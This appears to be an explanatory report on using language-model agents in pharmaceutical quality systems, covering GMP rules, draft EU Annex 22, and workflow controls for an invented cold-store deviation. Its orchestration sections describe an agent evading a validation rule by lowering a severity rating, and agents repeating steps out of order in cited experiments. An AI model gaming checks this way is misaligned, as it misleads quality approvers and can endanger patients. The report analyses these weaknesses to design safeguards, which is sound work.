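# AI agents inside regulated quality systems: permissions, human review, audit records and safe failure

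## Regulated quality systems and the agents used in them

A quality system is the set of documented procedures, roles and records a company uses to control the quality of its product. The law requires makers of medicines and medical devices to run one, and government inspectors visit to check it. The legal rules for manufacturing medicines are called good manufacturing practice, or GMP. They exist because testing alone cannot establish a medicine's quality. Many tests destroy the sample, so a laboratory examines only a few vials out of many thousands, and the company must use its records to show how it made, stored and handled the rest.

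Much of the work in regulated quality systems is reading and writing, so it is an obvious place to try language models. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes language-model agents entering pharmaceutical quality management and taking on tasks that call for judgement. Most of the controls around those agents come from rules that regulators wrote for people and ordinary software.

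### What a quality system contains

Work in a regulated plant follows controlled documents such as procedures, specifications and test methods. Each has a version number, an approval signature and an effective date. When a new version takes effect, the firm withdraws the old one. An operator who follows a withdrawn version has made an error even if the product comes out fine.

The quality unit signs those documents. It consists of the people with legal authority to approve or reject product, procedures and specifications. It is separate from production, so the manager who needs a batch shipped does not decide whether it ships.

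A deviation is a recorded departure from an approved procedure or limit. Rombach and colleagues give as examples a contaminated raw material found at incoming inspection, a test result outside its specification and a machine that breaks down mid-batch. In the process they describe, staff record the event, classify its severity and contain it, for instance by setting affected material aside. They then look for the root cause, often with a structured method such as the "5 Whys", in which the investigator keeps asking why until the answers are no longer symptoms. They track the response to that cause as a corrective and preventive action (CAPA). Someone with authority who did not investigate the deviation must approve the CAPA. Others carry it out, and someone later checks that it worked before the case is closed.

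Batch release is the decision that lets a batch leave the firm's control. In the European Union, a Qualified Person named on the manufacturing licence certifies each batch. In the United States, the quality unit decides. Both rely on the records, and an unresolved deviation that affects the batch normally delays its release.

Many firms keep all this in an electronic quality management system, which also moves each case from step to step. SimplerQMS's *EU Annex 11* is a vendor's page, so it is a fair guide to what such products offer. It lists deviation management, CAPA, change control, training, electronic signatures, role-based access and audit trails (secure, time-stamped records of who or what created, changed or deleted data).

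The cost of poor quality helps explain the interest in automation. Rombach and colleagues cite industry estimates that put it at 25–40% of operating expenses for pharmaceutical firms, compared with 4–8% for semiconductor firms. One of the two sources for the pharmaceutical figure dates from 2004, so that figure deserves some caution. Rombach and colleagues also cite a consultancy's count of 2,953 drug-manufacturing inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in fiscal year 2023. A bad inspection can lead to a public warning letter or a recall.

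### Validation and ALCOA+

A firm must validate software before relying on it in this setting, which means producing documented evidence that the system meets its approved requirements. The firm writes down what the system has to do, works out which failures could harm a patient, a product or a record, tests against the requirements, and keeps all the results, including failed tests. After approval, the firm must assess any change to the system and may need to run new tests. *Revision of PIC/S PI 006* (2026) summarises the newest recommendations, which the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, put into force on 1 October 2026. Under these recommendations, validation continues for the life of the system, and how much a firm needs depends on scientific rationale and risk.

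This is manageable with conventional software because the same input usually gives the same output, so a passed test stays informative until somebody changes something. A language model can word its answer differently on each run, and a supplier that hosts the model may replace it.

Validation concerns the system. For the data inside it, the industry uses a checklist with the acronym ALCOA+. The five letters and the four additions behind the plus sign are easiest to see with a temperature reading from a refrigerator:

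- Attributable: the record shows which person or device took the reading.
- Legible: people can read and understand it for as long as the firm must keep it.
- Contemporaneous: the entry dates from the moment of the reading, not from the end of the shift.
- Original: the firm keeps the first capture (here the sensor's own data file) or a verified copy of it.
- Accurate: the value matches what the sensor measured, and a correction leaves the earlier value visible.
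- Complete: nothing is missing, including readings that somebody would rather not have seen.
- Consistent: dates, times and sequence agree with the other records of the same event.
- Enduring: the record sits on a medium that will outlast the retention period.
- Available: staff and inspectors can retrieve it when they ask for it.

Technology Networks' *Draft Annex 11 Revision* traces the tightening of European rules on computerised systems to the falsified data discovered at Able Laboratories in 2005 and the many similar problems that inspectors found afterwards. The same article notes that the EU's draft chapter on documentation introduces ALCOA++, a longer version of these principles that usually adds the term "traceable".

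Among the ALCOA principles, agents particularly complicate the requirements that records be attributable and original. If an agent drafts a paragraph and an investigator pastes it into a deviation record under her own name, the record no longer shows who wrote it. If an agent summarizes a temperature log, the summary can't replace the log as the original record, however fluent it is.

### What makes software an agent

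A chatbot answers a question with text, and a person carries out any next steps. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling software tools. For example, an agent asked to draft an investigation of a deviation might make a plan, search for earlier cases, read two of them, find that one refers to a procedure, fetch the procedure and revise the plan.

Each of those actions is a tool call, which is a request from the agent to another system to read data or change a record. The model only produces text. Some of that text follows a fixed format that gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model reads this text, runs the request and returns the result as new input, and the model then produces its next step. Because this software always sits between the model's request and the official record, it can refuse the request.

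*The Role of Humans in the AI Age* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2026) describes an agent in regulated work as having a dedicated role and a set of admissible activities and tools. It also counts a chat product with web search as a form of agentic AI. That seems right, but it makes the label too broad to be of much use. For a quality system, it is more useful to distinguish tool calls that read from those that write. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm if somebody believes it, but an agent's wrong entry in a deviation record remains there for the next investigator and the inspector, whether or not anybody noticed it at the time.

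When several agents, tools and people share a task, an orchestrator determines which of them acts next. It might send a new deviation to an agent for a first draft, pass the draft to an investigator, and wait for a response. The orchestrator can be a conventional workflow program that follows a fixed sequence or another language model that selects each step during the task. Which type is used greatly affects how far a regulated process can rely on it.

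Conventional workflow software has run quality processes for decades, but Rombach and colleagues argue that agents can do tasks that no rule engine can. Their examples include judging whether a supplier's letter really addresses the root cause, and forming a hypothesis from laboratory reports, three earlier deviations involving the same material and last quarter's audit finding. They also warn that an agent's output can be well formed and wrong. A workflow program can confirm that a severity rating exists and is one of the allowed values, but not that the rating is correct. Their paper is a research agenda, so they argue that agents suit this work without measuring how well they suit it. Simpler tools are already in use. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European manufacturer whose AI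 tool read the description of an incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk class and the content of the CAPA. The quality team approved each classification.

### The rules and where they stand

Seven rule sets come up repeatedly. They differ in legal force as well as in subject.

- 21 CFR Part 211, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets GMP for finished medicines, including the storage of their ingredients. It is binding and in force.
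- 21 CFR Part 11 sets the conditions on which the FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper. It is binding and has been in force since 1997.
- 21 CFR Part 820, the Quality Management System Regulation, covers medical devices and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485:2016 by reference. It is binding and took effect on 2 February 2026.
- EU GMP Annex 11 covers computerised systems in medicines manufacturing. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) came into operation on 30 June 2011 and remains the current version. It describes itself as guidance on interpreting the GMP directives.
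- The 2025 draft of Annex 11 would replace that version. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* promises stronger provisions on suppliers, data integrity, audit trails, signatures and security; Technology Networks counts 111 clauses. It is not in force.
- Draft Annex 22 would add the first EU GMP annex on artificial intelligence, and its consultation text would keep language models out of critical applications, meaning uses with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It is not in force.
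- The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI across all sectors according to risk. It is binding and partly in application, with the duties for high-risk systems still to come.

Annex 11 is guidance, not law, but inspectors work from it and a firm that departs from it has to defend its alternative. Rules for veterinary medicines now show the difference between guidance and law. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains that since 16 July 2026 those manufacturers have had their own GMP regulations, in which a directly binding "shall" replaces the "should" of the old guidance.

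PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) records that the two drafts were open for comment together from 7 July to 7 October 2025. Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) consulted outside experts on generative AI again in the summer of 2026. The EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending the final texts of both annexes to the Commission, which would then still have to publish them. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November, and PIC/S had announced no adoption of either annex by 12 November. The Commission published a smaller revision, a new Annex 19 on retained samples, on 23 June 2026, and it took effect three months later. With a similar gap, the new annexes would take effect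 in 2027 even if the Commission published them before the end of 2026.

Until then, according to the software vendor Scilife, firms apply the technology-neutral requirements of the 2011 annex to AI, along with existing guidance on validation and risk management. In the United States, Part 211 also has no clause on AI, but Scilife reports that an FDA warning letter of April 2026 included a separate subsection on the inappropriate use of AI in manufacturing.

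Many documents give outdated dates for the AI Act. Rombach and colleagues, for instance, say the high-risk duties bind from 2 August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, with staggered dates for the provisions it changed. According to IntuitionLabs, another vendor, the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the laws in its Annex I. Medicines manufacturing is not among the Annex III uses, and Annex I covers medical devices but not medicines. An agent that drafts deviation reports therefore probably falls outside the high-risk class, while AI inside a device may well fall within it.

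The European law that underpins GMP is changing too. Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026) explains that a new directive replaces Directive 2001/83/EC, the current legal basis for the Qualified Person role. The Official Journal published the new legislation on 3 December 2026, and it applies from December 2028, according to HealthStat.gr's *Δημοσιεύτηκε η νέα φαρμακευτική νομοθεσία στην Ευρώπη* (2026).

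### An invented case: the cold store

The following case is invented. A company makes an injectable medicine and keeps two lots of its drug substance, the active ingredient before formulation, in a cold store with limits of 2 °C and 8 °C. Early one Sunday the temperature rises to 11.6 °C, and it stays above the upper limit for three hours and forty minutes.

The company uses an agent for investigations. The agent can read the quality system, the document store and the laboratory system, and it can write drafts in the quality system. It cannot sign anything or change the status of a record or a lot. It also cannot read the temperature-monitoring system, so it can read the temperature trace only after somebody attaches the file to the deviation record. The orchestrator is a workflow program that calls the agent at fixed steps.

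Three people work with the agent. The investigator owns the deviation record and its conclusions. The quality approver belongs to the quality unit and has taken no part in the investigation. The system owner is responsible for the agent's configuration, access rights and validation, and has no authority over the two lots.

| Step | What people do | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and containment | The on-call technician answers the alarm and finds the door ajar; the warehouse puts both lots on hold | Nothing |
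| Recording | The investigator opens a deviation and attaches the temperature trace and alarm log | Drafts the description of the event |
| Classification | The investigator proposes a severity; the quality approver confirms or changes it | Finds the classification procedure and earlier excursions, and suggests a severity with reasons |
| Effect on the product | The investigator judges whether existing data cover the excursion and orders tests if they do not | Collects stability results and permitted excursion limits, and drafts an assessment |
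| Root cause | The investigator examines the door, interviews staff and settles on a cause | Searches for related deviations and drafts possible causes |
| CAPA | The investigator proposes actions; the quality approver approves them; engineering carries them out | Drafts the plan and looks up how earlier actions turned out |
| Decision on the lots | The quality approver releases each lot for use or rejects it | Nothing |
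| Effectiveness check and closure | After three months the investigator reviews the door and the alarms; the quality approver closes the record | Drafts the closing summary |

The agent is most useful when it searches for related deviations. It finds two earlier cases involving the same door, eight and fourteen months old, each of which ended with a reminder to staff to shut it properly. The investigator then inspects the door and finds that the latch is worn, so the reminders could not have fixed the problem.

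The product assessment is the most worrying step. If the agent took its excursion limits from a superseded stability report, and those limits were looser than the current ones, the draft would read just as well and its arithmetic would be correct. The quality approver would then be reviewing a coherent argument for releasing material that may have degraded.

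## Which quality tasks a language-model agent may perform

European regulators have proposed that manufacturers keep language models out of work with a direct impact on product quality. It is unclear how this would apply to the agent in the cold-store case. The quality approver decides what happens to the two warm lots, but only after reading the agent's draft assessment. Whether a rule permits the agent to work on that assessment depends partly on how much of it the agent does.

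### The six decision levels

*Pharma's Next AI Problem Is Authority* (Drapeau, 2026) sorts an agent's activities into six decision levels. An agent observes when it retrieves or monitors information, and interprets when it gives that information a meaning, for example by spotting a recurring fault. It recommends when it proposes an action, and decides when it selects an outcome, such as a severity class from a fixed list. It executes when it changes the state of a regulated workflow, and approves when it makes a determination for which somebody is accountable under GMP.

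This is one writer's proposal in a trade magazine, and no regulator has adopted it. But it follows GMP's existing distinction between doing work and having authority over the result. In the US, as Drapeau points out, 21 CFR 211.22 gives that authority to the quality unit, whoever did the work.

The agent in the cold-store case stays within the first three levels:

| Step | Highest level the agent reaches | What going further would look like |
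|---|---|---|
| Detection and containment | None | Watching the temperature feed (observe) |
| Recording | Interpret: it selects the facts for the description | Proposing containment measures (recommend) |
| Classification | Recommend: it suggests a severity | Setting the severity (decide) |
| Effect on the product | Recommend: its draft concludes that existing data do or do not cover the excursion | Choosing the conclusion that stands in the record (decide) |
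| Root cause | Interpret: it groups earlier deviations and drafts possible causes | Proposing one cause for adoption (recommend) |
| CAPA | Recommend: it drafts the plan | Opening the CAPA and assigning the work (execute) |
| Decision on the lots | None | Assembling the file for the approver (observe) |
| Effectiveness check and closure | Interpret: it summarises three months of alarms and door checks | Closing the record (approve) |

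Little separates "execute" from the permission level below it. The agent already writes drafts into the quality system, but this does not change the record's status. If saving a draft automatically moved the record to "ready for review", the agent would be executing even though its instructions had not changed.

The levels also don't rank risk perfectly. Drapeau contrasts two workflows that both have a human in the loop. In one, the software observes, a person decides and the software executes. In the other, the software does everything up to execution and a person approves at the end. An agent that opens a CAPA after the investigator has chosen it has less influence on the outcome than one that only makes a recommendation but has selected all the evidence itself.

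An entry such as "AI supports CAPA" in a company's software inventory could describe any of the six levels. An agent might retrieve earlier deviations involving the cold-store door (observe), find that two rounds of reminders had failed (interpret) or propose a new latch (recommend). It might also choose replacement over repair (decide), open the CAPA and assign it to engineering (execute), or close it after three months (approve). An error at the observe level may mean the investigator misses a lead, while an error at the approve level leaves the firm with a closed record for a repair that no authorised person checked.

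Evidence that an agent does one of these tasks well is weak evidence that it can do the others. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, compares retrieving and summarising related deviations with determining the probable root cause. Both tasks use the same model and records, but a claim that an agent can do the second needs much more support.

### What the draft annex covers

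The consultation text of PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies where a manufacturer of medicines or active substances uses an AI model in a critical application, for instance to sort product into "accept" and "reject". The model must have learned its function from training data, and it must be static (its parameters don't change during use) and deterministic (identical inputs always produce identical outputs). A camera system that looks for cracked vials could meet all three conditions.

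The draft annex does not cover models that continue to learn during use or models whose output can vary, and it rules out both for critical work. It also names generative AI and large language models and states that "such models should not be used in critical GMP applications".

Firms may use language models in non-critical work, but people with adequate qualifications and training should always be responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their intended use. For such work, firms "may" consider the rest of the annex where applicable, including its provisions on test data, explanations and monitoring.

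Drapeau notes that the draft never uses the word "agent". The exclusion still covers an agent built on a language model because the model is generative.

In the cold-store case, releasing a lot is clearly critical, and finding the current classification procedure is not, on any ordinary reading. The suggested severity and the product assessment are much harder to judge, because the drafters define a critical application by its "direct impact" and do not list which quality tasks are critical and which are not. A firm would argue that any impact is indirect because the investigator judges the agent's draft before it can affect the lots. Most of what this agent does would depend on an inspector accepting that argument.

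### The argument for the exclusion

The draft contains no explicit argument for excluding language models. The exclusion follows the passage on deterministic output with the words "Following the above", which suggests this reasoning:

1. A critical application needs a validated state.
2. A validated state needs repeatable output, because otherwise a passed test says nothing reliable about tomorrow.
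3. Language models do not guarantee repeatable output.
4. Manufacturers should therefore not use language models in critical applications.

The first premise is fairly secure for software, since the case for validation is strongest where an error could reach a patient. However, people make critical decisions every day without being validated. Firms instead train them, qualify them for particular tasks, and hold them to procedures.

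The second premise is too strong. Drapeau's counterexample is the cell-based potency assay, a laboratory test that uses living cells and gives somewhat different results each time. Laboratories validate such assays by characterising the variation, setting limits on it and monitoring it. They need the error rate to be known and stable.

The same can hold for a classifier of deviations. If a firm runs a model on 300 representative past cases and finds no serious misclassification, it can be roughly 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below 1%. A model with a 1% error rate would classify all 300 cases without a serious error only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This reasoning works even if the model's wording changes between runs, but it requires that future cases resemble the test cases and that the model stays the same.

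Repeatability isn't enough for safety either, because a tool can make the same error consistently. The deviation classifier in Pharmaceutical Online's account rated every event at one site medium or low, including some that deserved a high rating. It had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. The classifier gave events lower ratings when familiar words from its training data, such as "sterile", were missing. Each classification looked plausible to the quality team, and reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results by site.

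The third premise is true of language models as firms normally run them. The model produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually samples from those probabilities. A firm can turn sampling off so that the software always takes the most likely token. This removes most of the variation between runs, though a hosted model's output may still differ slightly because of how servers group requests and round numbers.

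A firm that ran a frozen model on its own hardware could probably get identical outputs from identical inputs. The draft would still exclude that model because it explicitly names language models. Determinism would also help less than it seems, because no two deviation descriptions are identical. In an investigation, the agent needs to treat differently worded accounts of the same event, such as a door left open, in the same way, and determinism does not ensure that.

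The argument from repeatability is therefore weak. The regulators could give better reasons, and several are implicit in the controls they drafted for other models. Drapeau identifies four of those controls that are hard to meet with language models.

- **Independent test data.** The drafters want proof that nobody used the test cases in training. A firm cannot inspect the enormous collection of text behind a commercial model, and Drapeau concludes that independence is unprovable. That goes too far. The draft itself suggests collecting test data after training has finished, and a firm could use confidential deviations recorded after the supplier froze the model.
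- **A frozen version.** A supplier can alter a hosted model, its standing instructions or its safety filters on its own schedule. Firms can reduce this problem by contract or by running a model themselves, so it is an objection to some ways of buying a model more than to language models as such.
- **Explanations.** For a critical application, the drafters want a record of which features of the input led to a result. A language model can produce a plausible account of its reasons, but that account is more generated text and need not describe the computation that produced the answer.
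- **Confidence scores.** The drafters suggest that a model might flag a case as "undecided" when its confidence is very low. A language model's token probabilities measure how likely the wording is, and it can give a high probability to a false statement.

The last two are much harder to fix with a contract or a better test set, and they make errors harder to notice. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency's page on its 2026 workshop, includes a question about uses where deficiencies may be hard to detect but have a high impact on the patient. A fluent assessment based on a superseded stability report is a good example. These two are the strongest reasons for caution about language models, and they would still apply even if the models' output never varied.

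A flat exclusion also has a practical advantage, because an inspector can apply it quickly and in the same way at every site. Under a risk-based rule, the inspector must judge each firm's evidence, including evidence about models that few inspectors have had reason to study.

### Variable people and fixed checks

Critics of the exclusion often reply that people vary too. Two investigators can reach different conclusions from the same temperature trace, and one investigator may reach different conclusions on different days. Drapeau argues that GMP relies on procedures, training, monitoring and personal accountability to manage this variation, rather than trying to make people deterministic. He thinks firms should qualify a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task.

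The draft partly supports this view. When a firm has tested a model less because a person makes the decision, the draft calls for the firm to monitor that person's training and consistency as it would in any manual process.

Regulators can tolerate variation among human investigators, but the controls designed for people may not work on a model. An investigator who is unsure can stop and ask a colleague, and a manager can question her about how she reached a conclusion. Her mistakes also stay mostly within her own cases, whereas a model used at ten sites can make the same mistake at all of them, as the packaging-site error suggests on a smaller scale.

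A stronger objection is that a firm could validate the whole workflow around an agent, even though one component varies. Drapeau's model for this is the aseptic process simulation, in which operators run a sterile filling line with a nutrient medium in place of the product, and the operators, equipment and room pass or fail together.

In the cold-store case, ordinary software could calculate the time above 8 °C from the temperature trace and reject a draft with a different figure. It could also check each cited stability report against the register of current documents and block any draft that relied on a withdrawn version. These checks give the same answer every time, and the second would catch the most worrying error.

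Fixed checks work because someone can state the correct answer in advance. They cannot establish that a worn latch caused the excursion, or that the agent considered every plausible explanation. The simulation analogy also fails here, because contamination in the medium grows until it visibly clouds the vial, whereas a poor investigation can look just like a good one for years.

The objection therefore supports letting an agent draft material when fixed checks can catch its important errors, but it gives much less support to letting an agent make the final decision on a cause or a product assessment.

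### When an early search shapes a later decision

The draft's distinction between critical and non-critical work depends on a firm being able to tell where the impact occurs. Drapeau gives the example of an agent that searches ten years of deviations and returns five. The output contains nothing false, and a reviewer can assess those five competently without knowing that the agent left out a sixth that mattered more.

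The cold-store lots could run into this problem. Suppose one of them had already spent two hours above 8 °C during delivery, and the warehouse had recorded the event under an old name for the substance. If the agent's search missed that record, its assessment would give the total exposure as three hours and forty minutes instead of five hours and forty minutes. Stability data often support only a limited total time outside the storage range, so this error at the "observe" level might lead the quality approver to release a lot that had exceeded its limit.

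Neither a broad nor a narrow reading of "direct impact" seems satisfactory. On a broad reading, the search is critical because it can change the decision on the lot. Nearly every other search in a quality system would also be critical, which would leave little for language models to do. On a narrow reading, only the final decision is critical, so a firm could make almost any use of a model non-critical by adding a signature at the end.

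It would be more useful to classify a task by the consequences of an unnoticed error and by whether the next person could notice the error without repeating the work. A reviewer can easily catch a badly worded summary of an alarm log when the log is attached. The firm needs a second way to find deviations that the agent's search misses, because those omissions are hard to notice. For example, a fixed database query for every event involving the lot number would keep the release decision from depending on the agent's search.

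Regulators have considered a similar change. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's inspectors' working group, told O'Connell (2026) in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the drafting group's main task is to decide whether the text can shift from separating deterministic and probabilistic models to considering a model's impact and how to reduce its risks.

### The consultation and the 2026 workshop

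Much of the pressure for that change came from responses to the 2025 consultation. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that one of the most significant themes was opposition to banning specific technologies such as language models. Many respondents preferred rules based on intended use, controls and oversight. In its response, ISPE (2025), an engineering society for the pharmaceutical industry, also asked regulators to harmonise their terms and risk-based approach with those of other authorities.

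In February 2026, industry associations again asked for a more flexible approach that could allow language models even in critical applications, provided there was a robust framework for managing risk, according to meeting notes in EMA (2026). The regulators replied that they were listening and had no position on the points raised.

Some industry documents require less. The international manufacturers' federation (IFPMA, 2026) describes generative AI as proposing text for reports and improving searches, with trained people in the loop. The agent in the cold-store case does roughly this work.

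These responses show what companies want, and they come from organisations whose members would benefit from a looser rule. They do not establish whether the proposed controls work, which the EMA tried to find out at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented their views in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed their contributions in a closed session on the second.

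The EMA asked how reliably guardrails, meaning technical limits and checks around a model, can prevent, detect or contain invented data and incorrect recommendations. It also asked what evidence would justify relying on guardrails, how they could remain effective after the underlying model changed, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient. If such decisions exist, a narrower ban could cover those decisions instead of a type of model.

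The EMA invited academics and other regulators as well as industry nominees, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns all six topics to presenters from industry associations. The EMA had asked presenters to report disagreements among the experts too, which may have offset this somewhat.

The agency expected the workshop to produce a report but does not appear to have published one, and the public draft still contains the exclusion. Holding a workshop on guardrails suggests that the drafting group was seriously considering a change, but it doesn't show what the group decided.

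In February 2026 the EMA expected to publish the final document by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027. The later date is consistent with the inspectors' target for sending the Commission a final text. A company designing an agent now can reasonably limit it to observing, interpreting and recommending, because it would then need less rework if the final text keeps the exclusion.

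### The American position

The FDA has no equivalent rule excluding certain types of model. Its January 2025 draft guidance, as Drapeau describes it, proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined context of use. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes Michael Davis, acting director of the agency's drug centre, who called AI a legitimate aid in creating documents and in GMP work. He said an expert from the firm's quality unit must clear any output before the firm acts on it. An American manufacturer could therefore use an agent, with human approval, to draft a document that the European text might not allow an agent to draft.

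The FDA itself announced in December 2025 that it was deploying agentic AI across the agency, including for premarket review, surveillance of marketed products, inspections and compliance. Four months later it sent the warning letter to a manufacturer whose quality unit had not adequately reviewed documents written by AI agents.

The two positions are compatible, although Drapeau sees some irony in them. The FDA's announcement shows that the agency considers agents useful for its own staff, but it provides no evidence that they work reliably in a manufacturer's quality system, where the records, tasks and consequences of an error are different.

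### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act applies separately from Annex 22, so an agent can be unsuitable for critical GMP work without being high-risk under the Act. The Act classifies AI as high-risk mainly in two cases. The first is AI that is itself a product covered by the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second is AI intended for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain decisions about employment, education and access to essential services.

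Neither route appears to cover an agent that drafts deviation reports for a medicines manufacturer. At a device manufacturer, AI that controls the dose in an infusion pump could well be high-risk, but an agent that drafts the company's CAPA plans probably is not, because it is not part of the pump.

How a company uses an agent can change the agent's risk class. Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If the company began using its agent to count which warehouse employees had left the door open, and put the totals into their appraisals, the agent could become high-risk without any change to its software. The high-risk duties for Annex III uses would not apply before December 2027, according to IntuitionLabs.

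The classification is still an interpretation of the law, as there is no official ruling on GMP agents. Arnold & Porter report that the July 2026 amendments clarified the scope of high-risk systems and safety components, and that the Commission consulted on classification guidelines in September 2026. At the June meeting, the EMA's data group asked Commission staff to assess how the amendments would affect medicines regulation.

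## How the workflow controls the order of steps

An agent can stay within its permitted decision level and still act at the wrong time. If the cold-store agent drafted the CAPA plan before the investigator had examined the door, it would probably propose reminding staff a third time, because the two earlier cases ended with reminders. The firm therefore has to control the order of the steps as well as their content.

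### Prompt-led and process-led orchestration

In prompt-led orchestration, the firm describes the procedure in the model's instructions and the model chooses each next step. Rombach and colleagues give ReAct, AutoGen and CrewAI, three common ways of building agents, as examples. For the cold store, the instructions might tell the agent to wait for a confirmed severity before assessing the product, and for a signed cause before drafting a CAPA plan. The model reads these instructions along with everything else it has received, and usually follows them. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) calls compliance under this design "a probabilistic outcome" and warns that, past some point, each extra rule competes with the others for the model's attention.

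In process-led orchestration, a workflow engine (conventional software) controls the order of steps instead of the language model. The firm writes a process model, a formal description of the states a record can be in and the steps each state permits. The engine tracks the record's state and opens the permitted steps, and the language model only supplies the content of an open step. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes a framework that sets the order of steps in source code. In the paper's internal measurements, this reduced token use by up to 66.7%, because the language model no longer needed the whole procedure in its context.

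A process model for the cold-store case might look like this:

| Step | What the record must contain before the step opens | Form of the agent's output |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | An open deviation with the temperature trace and alarm log attached | Text, plus start time, duration and peak temperature |
| Classification | A description that the investigator has accepted | Minor, major or critical, with reasons |
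| Effect on the product | A severity that the quality approver has confirmed | "Covered" or "not covered" for each lot, with the stability reports used |
| Root cause | A severity that the quality approver has confirmed | Possible causes, each linked to evidence |
| CAPA | A cause that the investigator has signed | Actions, each with a proposed owner and due date |
| Decision on the lots | A signed product assessment, a signed cause and the results of any tests | None |
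| Effectiveness check and closure | Completed actions and three months of door and alarm data | A summary linked to those data |

A workflow can let steps run in parallel. Here, the product assessment and the search for a cause open at the same time.

### The severity classification, step by step

Rombach and colleagues use the example of classifying a deviation to show how the engine and the language model would interact. In this example, "critical" is a severity class and is unrelated to the "critical applications" of draft Annex 22.

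1. The engine reaches the state in which the deviation needs a severity, and enables the step CLASSIFY_SEVERITY.
2. A mediation layer, the software between the engine and the language model, builds the prompt. It inserts the description of the event, the relevant passages of the procedure and the severities that earlier cases received.
3. The layer specifies a typed output, meaning an answer in a fixed format with a fixed set of allowed values. Here the values are minor, major and critical.
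4. The language model returns its classification.
5. The layer checks that the answer is one of the three values. It also checks a rule attached to one of them, that a critical deviation triggers a mandatory notification to the regulator.
6. If both checks pass, the layer accepts the answer and the engine moves on. If either fails, the layer prompts the model again and names the rule that the answer broke.

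The language model can't skip the step or jump ahead, because no other step is available to it. Rombach and colleagues call this compliance by construction, meaning that the architecture makes it impossible to run steps in the wrong order, miss approvals or skip mandatory steps. They contrast it with monitors that catch a violation after it has happened, when an inspector of a regulated process could already write it up.

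In the cold-store case, an accepted answer would just move the record to a state such as "severity suggested", where the only next step available is for the investigator to make their own proposal.

The repeat in step 6 has a weakness that Rombach and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the agent returns "critical" but marks the notification as unnecessary, and the layer sends back a message that a critical deviation requires one. The agent can remove the contradiction by adding the notification or by lowering the severity to major, and either answer passes. A safer design would have the engine itself create the notification task whenever the confirmed severity is critical, so that the agent never supplies that field. The firm should also keep the rejected first answer where the investigator can see it.

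### The sequencing rule in Part 11

The US regulation *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR, 21 CFR 11.10(f)) requires "operational system checks to enforce permitted sequencing of steps and events, as appropriate". A closed system is one where the people responsible for the records also control who has access.

When the FDA (1997) issued the rule, it explained that the firm sets the order of steps and the computer system checks that it is followed. Some commenters wanted to limit the checks to critical steps. The agency refused because a step that is not critical in itself may still have to happen at the right time relative to others. It also counted creating, changing or deleting a record as an event, so an agent probably causes an event when it saves a draft in a deviation record.

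The FDA wrote Part 11's requirement for sequencing checks long before language models existed, so applying it to prompts is a matter of interpretation. But an instruction that a model may or may not follow is hard to describe as a system check. A firm that uses prompts to control the order of an agent's steps could still comply if the quality system behind the agent refused any entry that came out of order, as many such systems already do. The words "as appropriate" also give firms some discretion. The requirement still applies, though. In its guidance on the scope of Part 11, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and record copying in the usual way, but it does not include sequencing checks in that list.

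### What experiments show about enforcing the order

Rombach and colleagues report no experiment in their position paper, and they say that compliance by construction has yet to be shown feasible. The closest measurements come from outside medicines manufacturing.

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents invented procurement projects with steps such as requesting quotations and choosing a vendor. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again without asking for them to be redone. An episode succeeded only if the agent carried out every eligible step once, repeated a step only when explicitly told to, and did nothing else. The table gives the success rates for one model, Qwen3-235B, on ten-step projects, with 128 episodes per cell.

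| What the agent received | Without reasoning at each turn | With reasoning at each turn |
|---|---|---|
| The project brief and the conversation | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "blocked" or "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, plus software that refused out-of-order actions | 98% | 95% |

In one episode, the model wrote that the checklist already showed a step as done and then repeated the step, so showing the agent an accurate status display is a weak control.

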